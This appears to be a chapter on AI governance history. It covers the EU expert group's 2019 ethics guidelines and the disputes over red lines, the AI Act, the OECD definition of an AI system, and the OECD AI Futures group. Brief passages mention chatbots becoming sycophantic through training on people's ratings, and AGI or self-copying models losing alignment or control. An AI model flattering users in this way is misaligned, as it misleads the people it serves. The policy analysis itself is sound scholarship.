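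Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, previously led the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated under a General Assembly mandate. More than 70 states have joined, none of which has nuclear weapons. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way could set a standard, discourage banks and suppliers from supporting these weapons, and bind states that might otherwise buy them. It would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. Members can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened, as when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to withdraw from the landmine treaty.

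Policymakers have also paid growing attention since 2023 to military AI in general, according to the 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Military AI includes software that recommends targets to a human commander, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not necessarily cover. The CCW group resumes in 2027, and states that want a treaty will have to decide whether to keep drafting there while starting talks elsewhere.

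## The European Union's ethics guidelines and the AI Act

The European Commission asked experts to write ethics guidelines for AI, whereas in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, diplomats wrote the texts and researchers attended as guests. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published the guidelines in April 2019 and policy recommendations that June. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, its first general law on AI. Several members of the group later spoke openly about their arguments, so it is possible to trace some ideas from the first draft to the law, including two that the group cut.

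### Appointing the group

The Commission presented an AI strategy in April 2018. It wanted European companies to catch up with American and Chinese ones, and it had to respond to public anxiety after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used Facebook data to target voters. It chose voluntary guidelines over a new law for two reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect that year, and Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung explain in *The European Union's AI Act* that officials could hardly treat it as outdated already. Industry also warned that regulation would push Europe further behind. Yeung was a member of the group that wrote the guidelines, and Smuha coordinated it until July 2019.

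According to the European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members*, the expert group on AI was to have at most 30 members and would normally decide by consensus. Any vote would need only a simple majority, and members on the losing side could attach their reasons to the report. Members were unpaid, and the Commission did not have to follow their advice. The Commission received nearly 500 applications and appointed 52 experts in June 2018, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018).

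Companies such as Google, IBM, Nokia, SAP and Airbus supplied 23 of the group's 52 members. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry members, half the group, when trade associations were included, and only four specialists in ethics. The other members came mostly from universities, consumer and civil rights organisations, and public agencies. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) cites internal documents showing that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only when one of its member unions gave one up.

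Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, defended the selection to the European Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022). He pointed out that the group also had to advise on investment, which required companies of different sizes and from different sectors. This is a reasonable argument for having many companies advise on investment, but a weaker one for the ethics guidelines, which the same people wrote first.

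The guidelines list Dignum, Rossi and Tallinn as members. Dignum represented Umeå University, Rossi represented IBM, and Tallinn represented his investment company, Ambient Sound Investments. Two of the three therefore represented companies, which suggests that the number of industry seats is only a rough guide to what members wanted.

### Where the principles came from

The AI HLEG published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. This first draft based its advice on five principles and credited them to the AI4People project. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi had written the project's 2018 paper with twelve others, including Dignum and Rossi. Four of the principles are standard in medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be fair. AI4People had added a fifth, "explicability", meaning that people should be able to understand how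 an AI system works and hold someone accountable for it.

The final guidelines dropped the principle of doing good and kept the other four, including "explicability". Most writers on AI say "explainability", so the rarer word is good evidence that Floridi, Dignum, Rossi and their co-authors shaped the text. However, they had condensed their list from six earlier ones, including the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles and the Montreal Declaration, from Bengio's university. Much of the content was therefore already shared among people who worked on AI ethics, and a different group of experts would probably have written something similar.

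The draft also listed ten practical requirements for AI systems, which the group later merged into seven. Smuha (2019) reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that more than 500 people and organisations commented during a six-week consultation. The two hardest disagreements were over which uses of AI should be prohibited and whether to discuss dangers from systems that did not exist yet.

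### The dispute over red lines

The group asked two members to define red lines, uses of AI that Europe should forbid outright. One was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented the association of European universities. The other was Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando. They held several workshops and, by Metzinger's account to Klöver and Fanta, proposed four kinds of ban:

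- research on autonomous weapons;
- scoring of citizens by the state, as in China;
- automated identification of people by their faces;
- AI systems that hide the fact that they are machines.

A leaked early draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed things that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. In the draft it published in December, the AI HLEG changed the heading to "Critical concerns raised by AI" and acknowledged there that its members disagreed on how worrying the listed uses were.

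Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had asked him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry representatives then threatened to walk out if the word stayed in the text. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

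This account comes from the losing side, but the leaked draft confirms that the term was included and later removed. The threat to leave worked for two reasons. Under the group's rules, a majority could have kept the red lines, but industry held half the seats, so its opponents needed the votes of some company members. The Commission also wanted guidelines that companies would adopt voluntarily, and a walkout by the companies would probably have made that impossible.

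All four topics stayed in the final guidelines, but as concerns rather than red lines. This was a loss for Metzinger, because a red line forbids a use whatever its benefits, whereas companies and governments can weigh a concern against profit or public security. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger noted that one sentence in the text still acknowledges that there may be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off. But the guidelines do not specify which situations those are. DataEthics' *A human-centric approach to AI*, an account from inside the group, likewise describes the published concerns as very general.

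### The dispute over long-term risks

In the second dispute, the main opponents were themselves specialists in ethics. The December draft had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns", which the AI HLEG called "highly controversial" among its members. It gave three examples:

- artificial consciousness, meaning AI systems that have experiences and might suffer;
- artificial moral agents, which form moral judgements of their own and act on them;
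- artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can build more powerful versions of itself without supervision and might lose its alignment with human values on the way.

The argument for including them was that the damage could be very large, though the drafters accepted that its probability might be very low. They therefore wanted money for research that would reduce the uncertainty. The consultation did not settle the matter. Smuha calls AGI the most blatant case of conflicting comments and says the public was divided in much the same way as the group.

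According to Klöver and Fanta, Dignum and Floridi threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document. The final guidelines have a short paragraph recommending regular reassessment of long-term concerns. The group moved the examples to a footnote, where it noted that some members took AGI and artificial consciousness seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta therefore slightly overstate the change when they write that the section disappeared completely.

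The report of the threat rests on one article, which drew on interviews with Metzinger and other members. Dignum does not seem to have published her own account, so her reasons are uncertain, but other critics of long-term risk have explained theirs. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that a focus on human survival seems neutral, because nobody favours extinction, but directs attention to imagined catastrophes with huge hypothetical numbers. Immediate harms are harder to count and involve political conflicts, so they get less attention. There was also a practical reason to leave the passage out. The guidelines were for organisations that build or use AI, and a company that sells software for sorting job applications can do something about bias but very little about self-improving AGI.

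Metzinger agreed that such scenarios were very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who helped him with late passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment. Outside the group, Avin and Belfield commented on the draft in *CSER advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, on behalf of the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. The centre later welcomed the finished guidelines.

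The people who wanted long-term risks in the text also differed in their concerns, which would require different policies. Tallinn is mostly concerned about human extinction, while Metzinger is more concerned about the suffering of machines. In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, Metzinger fears that engineers could create conscious systems by accident and copy them in vast numbers, which would multiply suffering. He wants a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it.

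The researchers in this group disagreed about which ethical concerns belong in policy. Like Metzinger, Dignum and Floridi did not want companies to decide what was ethical. But they reportedly used the same threat against his long-term concerns that industry had used against his red lines, and it worked both times. This is hard to reconcile with Haas's idea of an epistemic community, whose members share a policy project.

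### The charge of ethics washing

On the day the guidelines came out, Metzinger attacked them in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He accused industry of ethics washing, which he defined in slides for the European Parliament as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The longer the debate lasts, the longer a company can keep a business model that a law might end. He thought governments did it too, by setting up commissions to discuss ethics when they could have legislated.

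He also objected to the central idea of "trustworthy AI". Only people can be trustworthy, he argued, and reliable AI would just help a dishonest government behave badly more effectively. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* quotes him calling the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". But in the same article he called them the best text in the world on the subject and pointed out that the United States and China had nothing comparable. Haggstrom quotes him praising the guidelines' legal basis in Europe's fundamental values. Metzinger wanted universities to take over the next stage, funded by part of the EU's AI investment.

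Bonefeld-Dahl saw the mixture of members as the group's strength. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a "breakthrough" because such a diverse group had reached it, and she wanted companies to try the guidelines before governments did more. The group's documents provide a better reply to the charge. The AI HLEG wrote in its draft that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation and should not deter it, and it recommended new laws two months after the final version.

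The charge seems half right. By several members' accounts, companies weakened the text. The group also stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, which Klöver and Fanta say suited DigitalEurope well. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) analysed 436 AI ethics charters and concluded that the companies and other organisations that publish them use them for communication and influence. But the Commission had decided against a new law before the group first met, so the companies in the group cannot have caused that decision. Any hope that the guidelines would prevent binding rules also failed, because the Commission proposed a law two years later.

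### From recommendations to a law

Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over red lines, shared responsibility for drafting the policy recommendations. The group published 33 of them in June 2019, on subjects from competitiveness and skills to regulation. One recommendation was for 720 professorships in AI ethics across Europe, but the Commission did not take it up.

The recommendations on regulation attracted less attention than the guidelines but went further. According to Smuha and Yeung, the group wanted rules proportionate to risk, with a precautionary approach where AI creates "unacceptable" risks. Public bodies would have to follow the guidelines. For companies, the group asked the Commission to consider compulsory assessments of the effect on fundamental rights, records that outsiders could check, oversight before a system goes on sale, and a way for people to get redress. It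 also asked governments to ban the mass-scale scoring of individuals, which had been one of Metzinger and Bergmann's red lines.

A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become president of the European Commission, promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI. Smuha and Yeung say we will never know whether the recommendations helped prompt her promise. In its overview of the group, however, the Commission describes the group's work as central to its own approach and credits the seven requirements with guiding the legislation that followed.

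The Commission's first official plan, its White Paper of February 2020, divided AI systems into high-risk and other systems and proposed new duties only for high-risk ones. It left out the expert group's idea of unacceptable risk. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and another member, the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had published the paper without waiting for the group's final results and that members had learned of it from the press. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They did welcome one proposal, to check high-risk systems before sale.

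In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act itself, and unacceptable risk was back. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps the proposal's four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk:** Article 5 bans a short list of practices.
- **High risk:** providers must meet detailed requirements before they sell the system. This level covers AI used in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.
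- **Limited risk:** people must be told that they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at AI-generated images.
- **Minimal risk:** the Act adds almost no duties for everything else, such as spam filters.

Parliament and the national governments later added a definition of AI based on the OECD's and separate rules for general-purpose models.

Gornet finds that the expert group's work had a notable influence on the Act, but so did the GDPR and the EU's product-safety law. A product-safety approach differs considerably from an ethical one. A manufacturer of toys or lifts checks the product against a standard, signs a declaration and puts a safety mark on it, and the Act applies much the same procedure to software that ranks job applicants. Smuha and Yeung criticise the 2021 proposal for giving the people affected by AI no rights, which suggests that on this point the proposal followed product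 law rather than the group's advice.

### What became of the seven requirements

The guidelines' influence on the Act is clearest in the seven requirements. Legislators listed them together in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the law but creates no duties, where they named the expert group and called the seven "non-binding" principles. The Act's articles contain binding versions of most of them, mainly for high-risk systems.

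| Requirement of 2019 | Duties in the AI Act | What stayed weak or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A person must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Only public bodies and some private users, such as banks and insurers, must assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, resistance to errors and attacks | Technical standards decide how much is enough |
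| Privacy and data governance | Training and test data must be relevant and of good quality | Privacy itself depends mostly on the GDPR |
| Transparency | Technical documents, automatic logs, instructions, notices about chatbots | People can demand an explanation only of certain high-risk decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers must look for bias in data and make systems accessible to disabled people | Diverse design teams and consultation with those affected |
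| Societal and environmental well-being | No general duty for high-risk systems | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Quality management, checks before sale, reports of serious incidents, a right to complain | Most providers check their own systems |

The sixth requirement, societal and environmental well-being, fared worst. EUobserver found a footnote in which the Commission explained that well-being was "too vague for a legal act and too difficult to operationalise". This is a reasonable criticism of an environmental requirement without a numerical target, but fairness is hardly more precise, and it partly became a legal duty.

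The assessment of fundamental rights is the best example of an idea from the group that was dropped and later restored. The experts asked for it in both their documents, but the Commission left it out of its proposal. Smuha and Yeung recount that Parliament put it back in June 2023 for all high-risk systems. Negotiators then narrowed it to public bodies and a few kinds of company. The experts had asked for it early, but many others, including human rights organisations, were also asking for it by then, so the experts cannot take sole credit.

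Parliament and the governments also agreed on an exception that the group had not recommended. A provider whose system falls in a high-risk area is exempt from most of the duties if the provider itself judges that the system poses no significant risk. It has to document and register that judgement, and authorities can challenge it. Smuha and Yeung think this exception further weakens protection that was already limited.

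### How the red lines returned

Three of the four deleted red lines came back in some form, though only two as prohibitions.

| Red line proposed in 2018 | Place in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned for public and private bodies, where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment or treatment in an unrelated context |
| Identification by face | Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions |
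| AI that hides that it is a machine | Allowed only with disclosure, unless it is obvious |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which excludes military uses |

The ban on social scoring has the clearest link to the experts. Metzinger and Bergmann wanted it in 2018, the whole group recommended it in June 2019, and the Commission proposed it in 2021 for public authorities. National governments and Parliament then extended it to companies. By that time, European politicians of most parties were citing Chinese social credit as something to avoid, so a ban would quite possibly have come without the group. The ban also required little sacrifice, since hardly any European company or ministry planned such a system.

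Facial recognition was much more contested, and most of the pressure for a ban came from people other than AI researchers. The Commission's proposal banned police from using live recognition, except in several situations. The EU's data protection authorities and a coalition of digital rights groups asked for a general ban on recognising people in public places. Access Now, one of the coalition's members, had served on the expert group and, as soon as the guidelines appeared, had urged the Commission to set red lines. In June 2023 Parliament voted for a complete ban on live recognition. National governments insisted on exceptions, and the final law lets police use it, usually with prior authorisation, to look for missing people and victims of trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes.

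Parliament also added most of the other bans in Article 5. These covered collecting facial images from the internet to build databases, emotion recognition at work and in schools, certain kinds of predictive policing, and using biometric data to sort people by traits such as race or religion. The negotiators accepted narrower versions of some of these bans. Companies had held half the seats in the expert group but had none in Parliament, so they could lobby its members but not stop the vote by threatening to leave.

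Some of the long-term concerns returned in the AI Act. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and a recital on the risks of such models mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. Five years earlier, many members of the expert group had thought comparable scenarios unrealistic. The new technology influenced legislators far more than Metzinger's draft did. The Act does not address artificial consciousness.

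### Where the Act stands in late 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts take effect at different times. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025.

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The EU's simplification package, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission mainly argued that the technical standards were not ready, so companies could not know exactly how to comply. Companies had lobbied for a delay, and many civil society organisations opposed it.

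Those standards matter for the experts' legacy because they settle what the Act leaves open. For example, the law requires "appropriate" accuracy and human oversight, and a standard must turn these into requirements that an engineer can test. European standards bodies write the standards in committees where, according to Gornet, large multinational companies are overrepresented and have considerable influence. Gornet interviewed committee members and found that those from universities and civil society often lacked the time and money to take part fully. Gornet also expects that the main standard on trustworthiness may largely repeat existing ethical and legal principles, because the committees avoid hard choices about values. If so, companies that have waited years for technical instructions will receive a document similar to the 2019 guidelines.

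The delay also reduces the number of systems that the duties will ever cover. A high-risk system on the market before the new date is generally exempt unless its provider later changes the design significantly, although systems for public authorities have to comply by 2030. Until December 2027, a company can sell software in the EU that ranks job applicants without most of the checks that the expert group recommended, subject only to older laws on privacy and discrimination.

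## The OECD's definition of an AI system

The EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems, apart from its separate rules for general-purpose models, and it takes its definition of an AI system almost word for word from the OECD. The OECD based its first version of the definition on a university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell therefore influenced the Act's scope before any government asked him to. He also helped explain the OECD's 2023 revision of the definition, and probably helped write it.

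### The agent in the textbook

Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) organised the subject around the agent, which is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. An agent perceives through sensors, such as a camera or a keyboard, and acts through effectors, such as a robot's arm or a screen. Something between the two selects an action based on what the agent has perceived so far. To judge the result, an observer needs a performance measure, a set of criteria for success.

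A bank's chatbot fits this description. It perceives the text a customer types, runs it through a large language model and acts by displaying a reply. The bank might use the share of correct answers as its performance measure.

A thermostat also counts as an agent, since it senses the temperature and switches on the heating. Such a broad definition does no harm in a textbook, because Russell and Norvig offered the agent as a tool for analysing systems and did not claim that it sorts everything into agents and non-agents. A law has to do that kind of sorting, because a company needs to know whether the rules cover its product.

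### The OECD AI Principles of 2019

In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group on AI, according to the drafting history that the OECD (2024) published with its principles. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society. The OECD's list of participants includes people from IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI, but none of the six researchers. Marko Grobelnik, a Slovenian AI researcher, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a Mexican telecommunications regulator, led its subgroup on the question "What is AI?"

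The group described an AI system as sensors and actuators with an "operational logic" between them. It acknowledged adapting this description from Russell and Norvig's textbook, which originally called actuators "effectors", and the group's diagram closely resembles theirs. Any committee of AI specialists would probably have used the same book, which was the standard introduction to the field. Russell therefore did not need to lobby to influence the first definition, but his influence did little for his ethical concerns, because the definition covers harmless systems as well as those he fears.

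The OECD Council adopted the definition on 22 May 2019 as part of its AI Principles. These call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and democratic values, and is transparent, secure and safe, with someone accountable for how it works. They also advise governments on areas such as research funding and skills. The Principles are not legally binding. The G20 adopted a version of them a month later.

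### What changed in 2023

OECD countries approved a new definition in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. The EU used most of it in Article 3(1) of the AI Act.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Activity | Can "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same as 2023 |
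| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | Same as 2023 |
| Environment influenced | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems "vary in their levels" | "designed to operate with varying levels" |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | Systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

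The bank's chatbot fitted the 2019 wording awkwardly. A letter of complaint that it writes for a customer is hardly a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, although the underlying model does predict each next word. The OECD resolved this by adding "content" to the list of outputs. It also changed the phrase "human-defined objectives" because it was unclear who had defined the chatbot's objectives.

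Engineers normally use "inference" to mean a finished model turning an input into an output, as when the chatbot answers a question. The OECD wanted "infers" to also cover the earlier stage, when developers derive the model from data. The change from "real" to "physical" is a small correction, since something that exists only on a computer, such as a bank account, can still be real.

Adaptiveness matters more to a regulator. If the bank keeps retraining its chatbot on conversations with customers, the results of a safety test done at release may no longer hold. The OECD's *What is AI?* points out that somebody would then have to vouch for every future version under all the data it might receive, which is much harder than testing a fixed system. However, a system does not have to adapt to count as AI. The chatbot meets both the 2023 definition and the AI Act's even if nobody changes it again.

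The two texts differ more on simple systems. The OECD accepts that a system's objectives can be contained in rules that people wrote, such as an instruction to stop at a red light. A recital in the AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A mail filter that moves every message containing the word "lottery" to the junk folder could therefore count as AI under the OECD's definition but not under the Act. A filter that learned from examples of spam would count under both.

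Some of the new wording began outside the OECD. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already listed "content" among the outputs, and the OECD said it had revised its text partly to support alignment with the EU. The final Act then adopted most of the OECD's revision.

### Why "human-defined" was removed

Russell explained the revision in a post for the OECD. Governments need a definition before they can legislate, he wrote, and a shared one makes it easier for their rules to work together. The OECD (2023) post also appears under the name of Karine Perset, who ran the organisation's AI policy observatory, so they may have written it jointly. The OECD later distinguished four cases:

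- **Explicit objectives:** a developer programs the goal directly, as in a game-playing system.
- **Objectives implicit in rules:** a driving system stops at red lights, but nobody has told it that the purpose is to avoid accidents.
- **Objectives implicit in training data:** a language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers may not know which goals that writing contains.
- **Objectives not fully known in advance:** a system learns what people want from its interactions with them.

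The chatbot belongs mainly to the third case. Its developers set an explicit target, to predict the next word, but people write to persuade, flatter and mislead as well as to inform, and a model that imitates them may pick up some of those aims. The old wording implied that somebody had chosen all the system's objectives, so a company could have argued that a system with unintended goals was not legally AI.

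The fourth case resembles Russell's own research. He has argued for years that it is dangerous to give a powerful machine a fixed objective, because people will probably leave out something they care about. He would prefer machines that are unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour. This resemblance is better evidence of his influence than the textbook, because the idea is much more distinctive. However, the idea appears in the explanation and only faintly in the definition.

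Others think the 2023 revision removed important signs of human involvement. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds two in the 2019 text, both gone from the revision: people define the objectives, and somebody designs the system. The EU restored "designed", but the definition in the new UN scientific panel's July 2026 report omits both that word and any mention of objectives.

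Salvaggio mainly criticizes that report. It describes chatbots as having developed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened the habit by training models on people's ratings of their answers, then released those models. A policymaker who thinks chatbots picked up sycophancy by themselves may overlook the training decisions that a law could address.

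Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, makes a similar objection in a legal handbook by Custis, Walker and colleagues. She writes that a system may set its own intermediate goals, but they still serve a goal that came from a person. She also dislikes the word "infers" because most readers associate it with thinking, and argues that the definition is broad enough to include traditional weather forecasting with physics equations.

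The OECD answers that one can always trace a system's objectives back to a human who started its development, and that it deliberately left liability to individual countries. This is a good answer for the AI Act, because other articles put duties on "providers" and "deployers". The maker of a chatbot has these duties even though Article 3(1) does not mention the maker. Salvaggio's criticism applies better to the UN report, which imposes no duties and can influence policy only through its account of the technology.

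In the same handbook, Nathan Walker, who teaches AI ethics and law at Rutgers University, suggests that American law should refer to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives". This compromise would cover the chatbot's unintended goals and still make clear that people are behind them.

### The definition in other laws

Garcia and Tursman write in their introduction to the handbook that legal definitions of AI almost always belong to one of four families. One is the OECD's, and the others come from a 2018 American defence law, an American bill on automated decisions and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Even the defence law is probably linked to Russell, because it refers to systems that think or act like a human or act rationally, and the textbook sorts approaches to AI in the same way.

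At the start of 2021, the US Congress passed a law on AI research that used most of the OECD's 2019 wording. Custis and colleagues report that Presidents Biden and Trump used that law's definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. American federal law therefore kept "human-defined objectives" after the OECD had dropped the phrase. Colorado used the newer wording, with few changes, in its 2024 law on AI and consumer protection.

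In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) traced this copying systematically. They searched three databases for papers published since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" appeared close to "AI system" or "AI model". They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also manually reviewed more than 80 documents, including laws, standards and policy papers from the EU, the United States and China. They counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models, with some double-counting.

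Sun and colleagues concluded that most definitions in regulations and standards go back to the textbook and the OECD's 2019 paper on its principles. For some documents the evidence is direct. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology states that it adapted its definition from the OECD's. For the AI Act, they rely more on matching phrases and supporting documents.

Regulators also copied some of the OECD's ambiguities. The OECD's 2019 paper allowed people to serve as a system's sensors or actuators. If a program calculates a credit score and a bank employee refuses the loan, it is unclear whether the employee is part of the AI system. The paper also listed physical parts alongside an abstract "operational logic" without mentioning the computer that runs it. Russell and Norvig had kept the abstract rule, the program and the machine separate, so the OECD introduced this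 confusion when it adapted their work.

The word "model" caused more trouble. In the textbook, it means an agent's knowledge of how the world works, which only some agents have. A chess program might use such a model to work out what will follow each move, but a program that only learns which moves tend to win has no model in this sense. The OECD's 2019 paper nevertheless described every AI system as having a model. In 2022 the organisation merged the model with the operational logic, and its 2024 memorandum used the word in at least five senses, including any function that turns inputs into outputs.

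This matters because the AI Act places different duties on providers of models and providers of systems. Sun and colleagues give the example of Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used to train it. The authority lifted the ban after OpenAI told users more about how it handled data. That changed the service, but the personal data may have remained in the model.

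Sun and colleagues propose separating the two by defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus everything else, including an interface. The bank's chat window would then belong to the system, and the numbers the developers adjusted in training to the model. This seems workable for language models and is much easier to apply than five competing definitions.

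### The Expert Group on AI Futures

Russell and Rossi got a formal role at the OECD in July 2023, when the organisation announced an Expert Group on AI Futures to study longer-term developments. They chair it with Michael Schönstein, a German government official who had belonged to the earlier expert group on the Principles. According to the OECD's announcement, the three worked with OECD staff for several months to choose members, looking for a range of professions, countries and positions in debates about AI.

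The group's membership was varied. Bengio and Walsh attended the second meeting, in September 2023, according to the OECD's (2024) summary. So did Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about human extinction, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of technology companies. Daniel Leufer came from the digital rights group Access Now. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members.

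The group only gives advice. The OECD's concept note describes 90-minute online meetings every six to eight weeks, which inform the OECD's staff and its working party of government delegates. Participants follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This encourages frankness but prevents outsiders from knowing which ideas came from Russell or Bengio.

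The group first had to decide what governments should worry about. OECD staff and members drew up 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions), and members scored each from 0 to 10 for importance and actionability. Importance combined the size of an effect with its probability. Actionability measured how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, mainly over the next 10 to 20 years, if they had the political will. The OECD also calculated how much members disagreed on each item.

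Some members doubted the scores. They suspected that people rate familiar subjects more highly, which might explain why AI safety scored well and why risks seemed more important than benefits. After further research and discussion, the OECD reduced the list to ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities, which it published in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). The OECD's summary numbers them, but the order does not seem to be a ranking.

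The benefits range from faster science and economic growth to better healthcare and more accountable public institutions. The OECD's *AI’s potential futures* lists these ten risks:

- sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation and disinformation;
- races in which companies or countries neglect safety;
- AI objectives that differ from what people want;
- concentration of power;
- serious accidents in critical systems;
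- invasive surveillance;
- governments that cannot keep up with the technology;
- systems whose decisions nobody can explain;
- greater inequality.

This list includes most of the six researchers' concerns. It omits autonomous weapons, which is unsurprising for an organisation that deals with economic and social policy. Loss of control appears only indirectly. The co-chairs' 2023 announcement mentioned an "inability to control superhuman intelligence", but the later summary discusses misaligned objectives, with the example of software that repeats past discrimination when sorting job applications. The summary adds that the consequences could be catastrophic.

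This was probably a compromise. The OECD (2024) reports that in June 2024 several members wanted to examine what would happen if AI matched human intelligence across most tasks by 2027 or sooner. Others thought the subject already got too much attention and helped large technology companies raise money. The EU expert group had fought over the same question, but nobody at the OECD is reported to have threatened to leave. Less was at stake there, since the members were advising on a research report that no company would have to follow.

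The OECD's policy priorities were less cautious and included clear rules on liability and explicit bans on "red line" uses, the kind of ban that the EU expert group had removed from its guidelines. By including liability, the OECD also dealt with part of the problem that Salvaggio sees in its definition.

At first, the OECD used the work mainly in its own discussions. The group's scenarios informed a Global Strategy Group meeting on the future of AI governance, according to the OECD (2025). The OECD also followed up the members' interest in risk thresholds, which are levels of computing power, capability or danger at which extra rules apply. It surveyed 166 experts from its network and received 45 responses to a public consultation. Respondents broadly agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone, but pointed out that reliable ways to measure the risks did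 not yet exist.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Bengio and Dignum also worked in the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada, France and other governments launched in 2020 to turn principles into practical projects. Bengio co-chaired its first working group on responsible AI. The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat and had many of the same member governments, so the two bodies' work overlapped.

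In July 2024 the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and the OECD's AI group agreed to merge. The merged body kept GPAI's name and brought non-members such as India and Brazil into the OECD's work on AI. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, a company blog post, describes the merger as taking shape at GPAI's meeting that November, which the writer attended. Bengio spoke remotely to the AI Futures group the same week.

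At that session Yuko Harayama, who headed the partnership's support centre in Tokyo, proposed three projects for 2025: AI agents, red lines in high-risk industries, and ways to build safety into AI systems from the start. The experts were interested in all three but mostly preferred to write scenarios of how AI's abilities might develop and affect particular sectors. They also warned against duplicating the partnership's many existing projects. The experts shared the final choice with the member governments, which were reviewing the proposals at the same time.

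## Open letters on advanced AI

Several members of the OECD's AI Futures group, who advise by invitation and in private, have also addressed governments and companies through open letters. Three of these statements attracted most of the attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had released the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, asked laboratories to pause training their largest models. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a single sentence on the risk of human extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, a hypothetical kind of AI that would outperform the best human minds.

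| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Demand | No training of systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | No superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to it |
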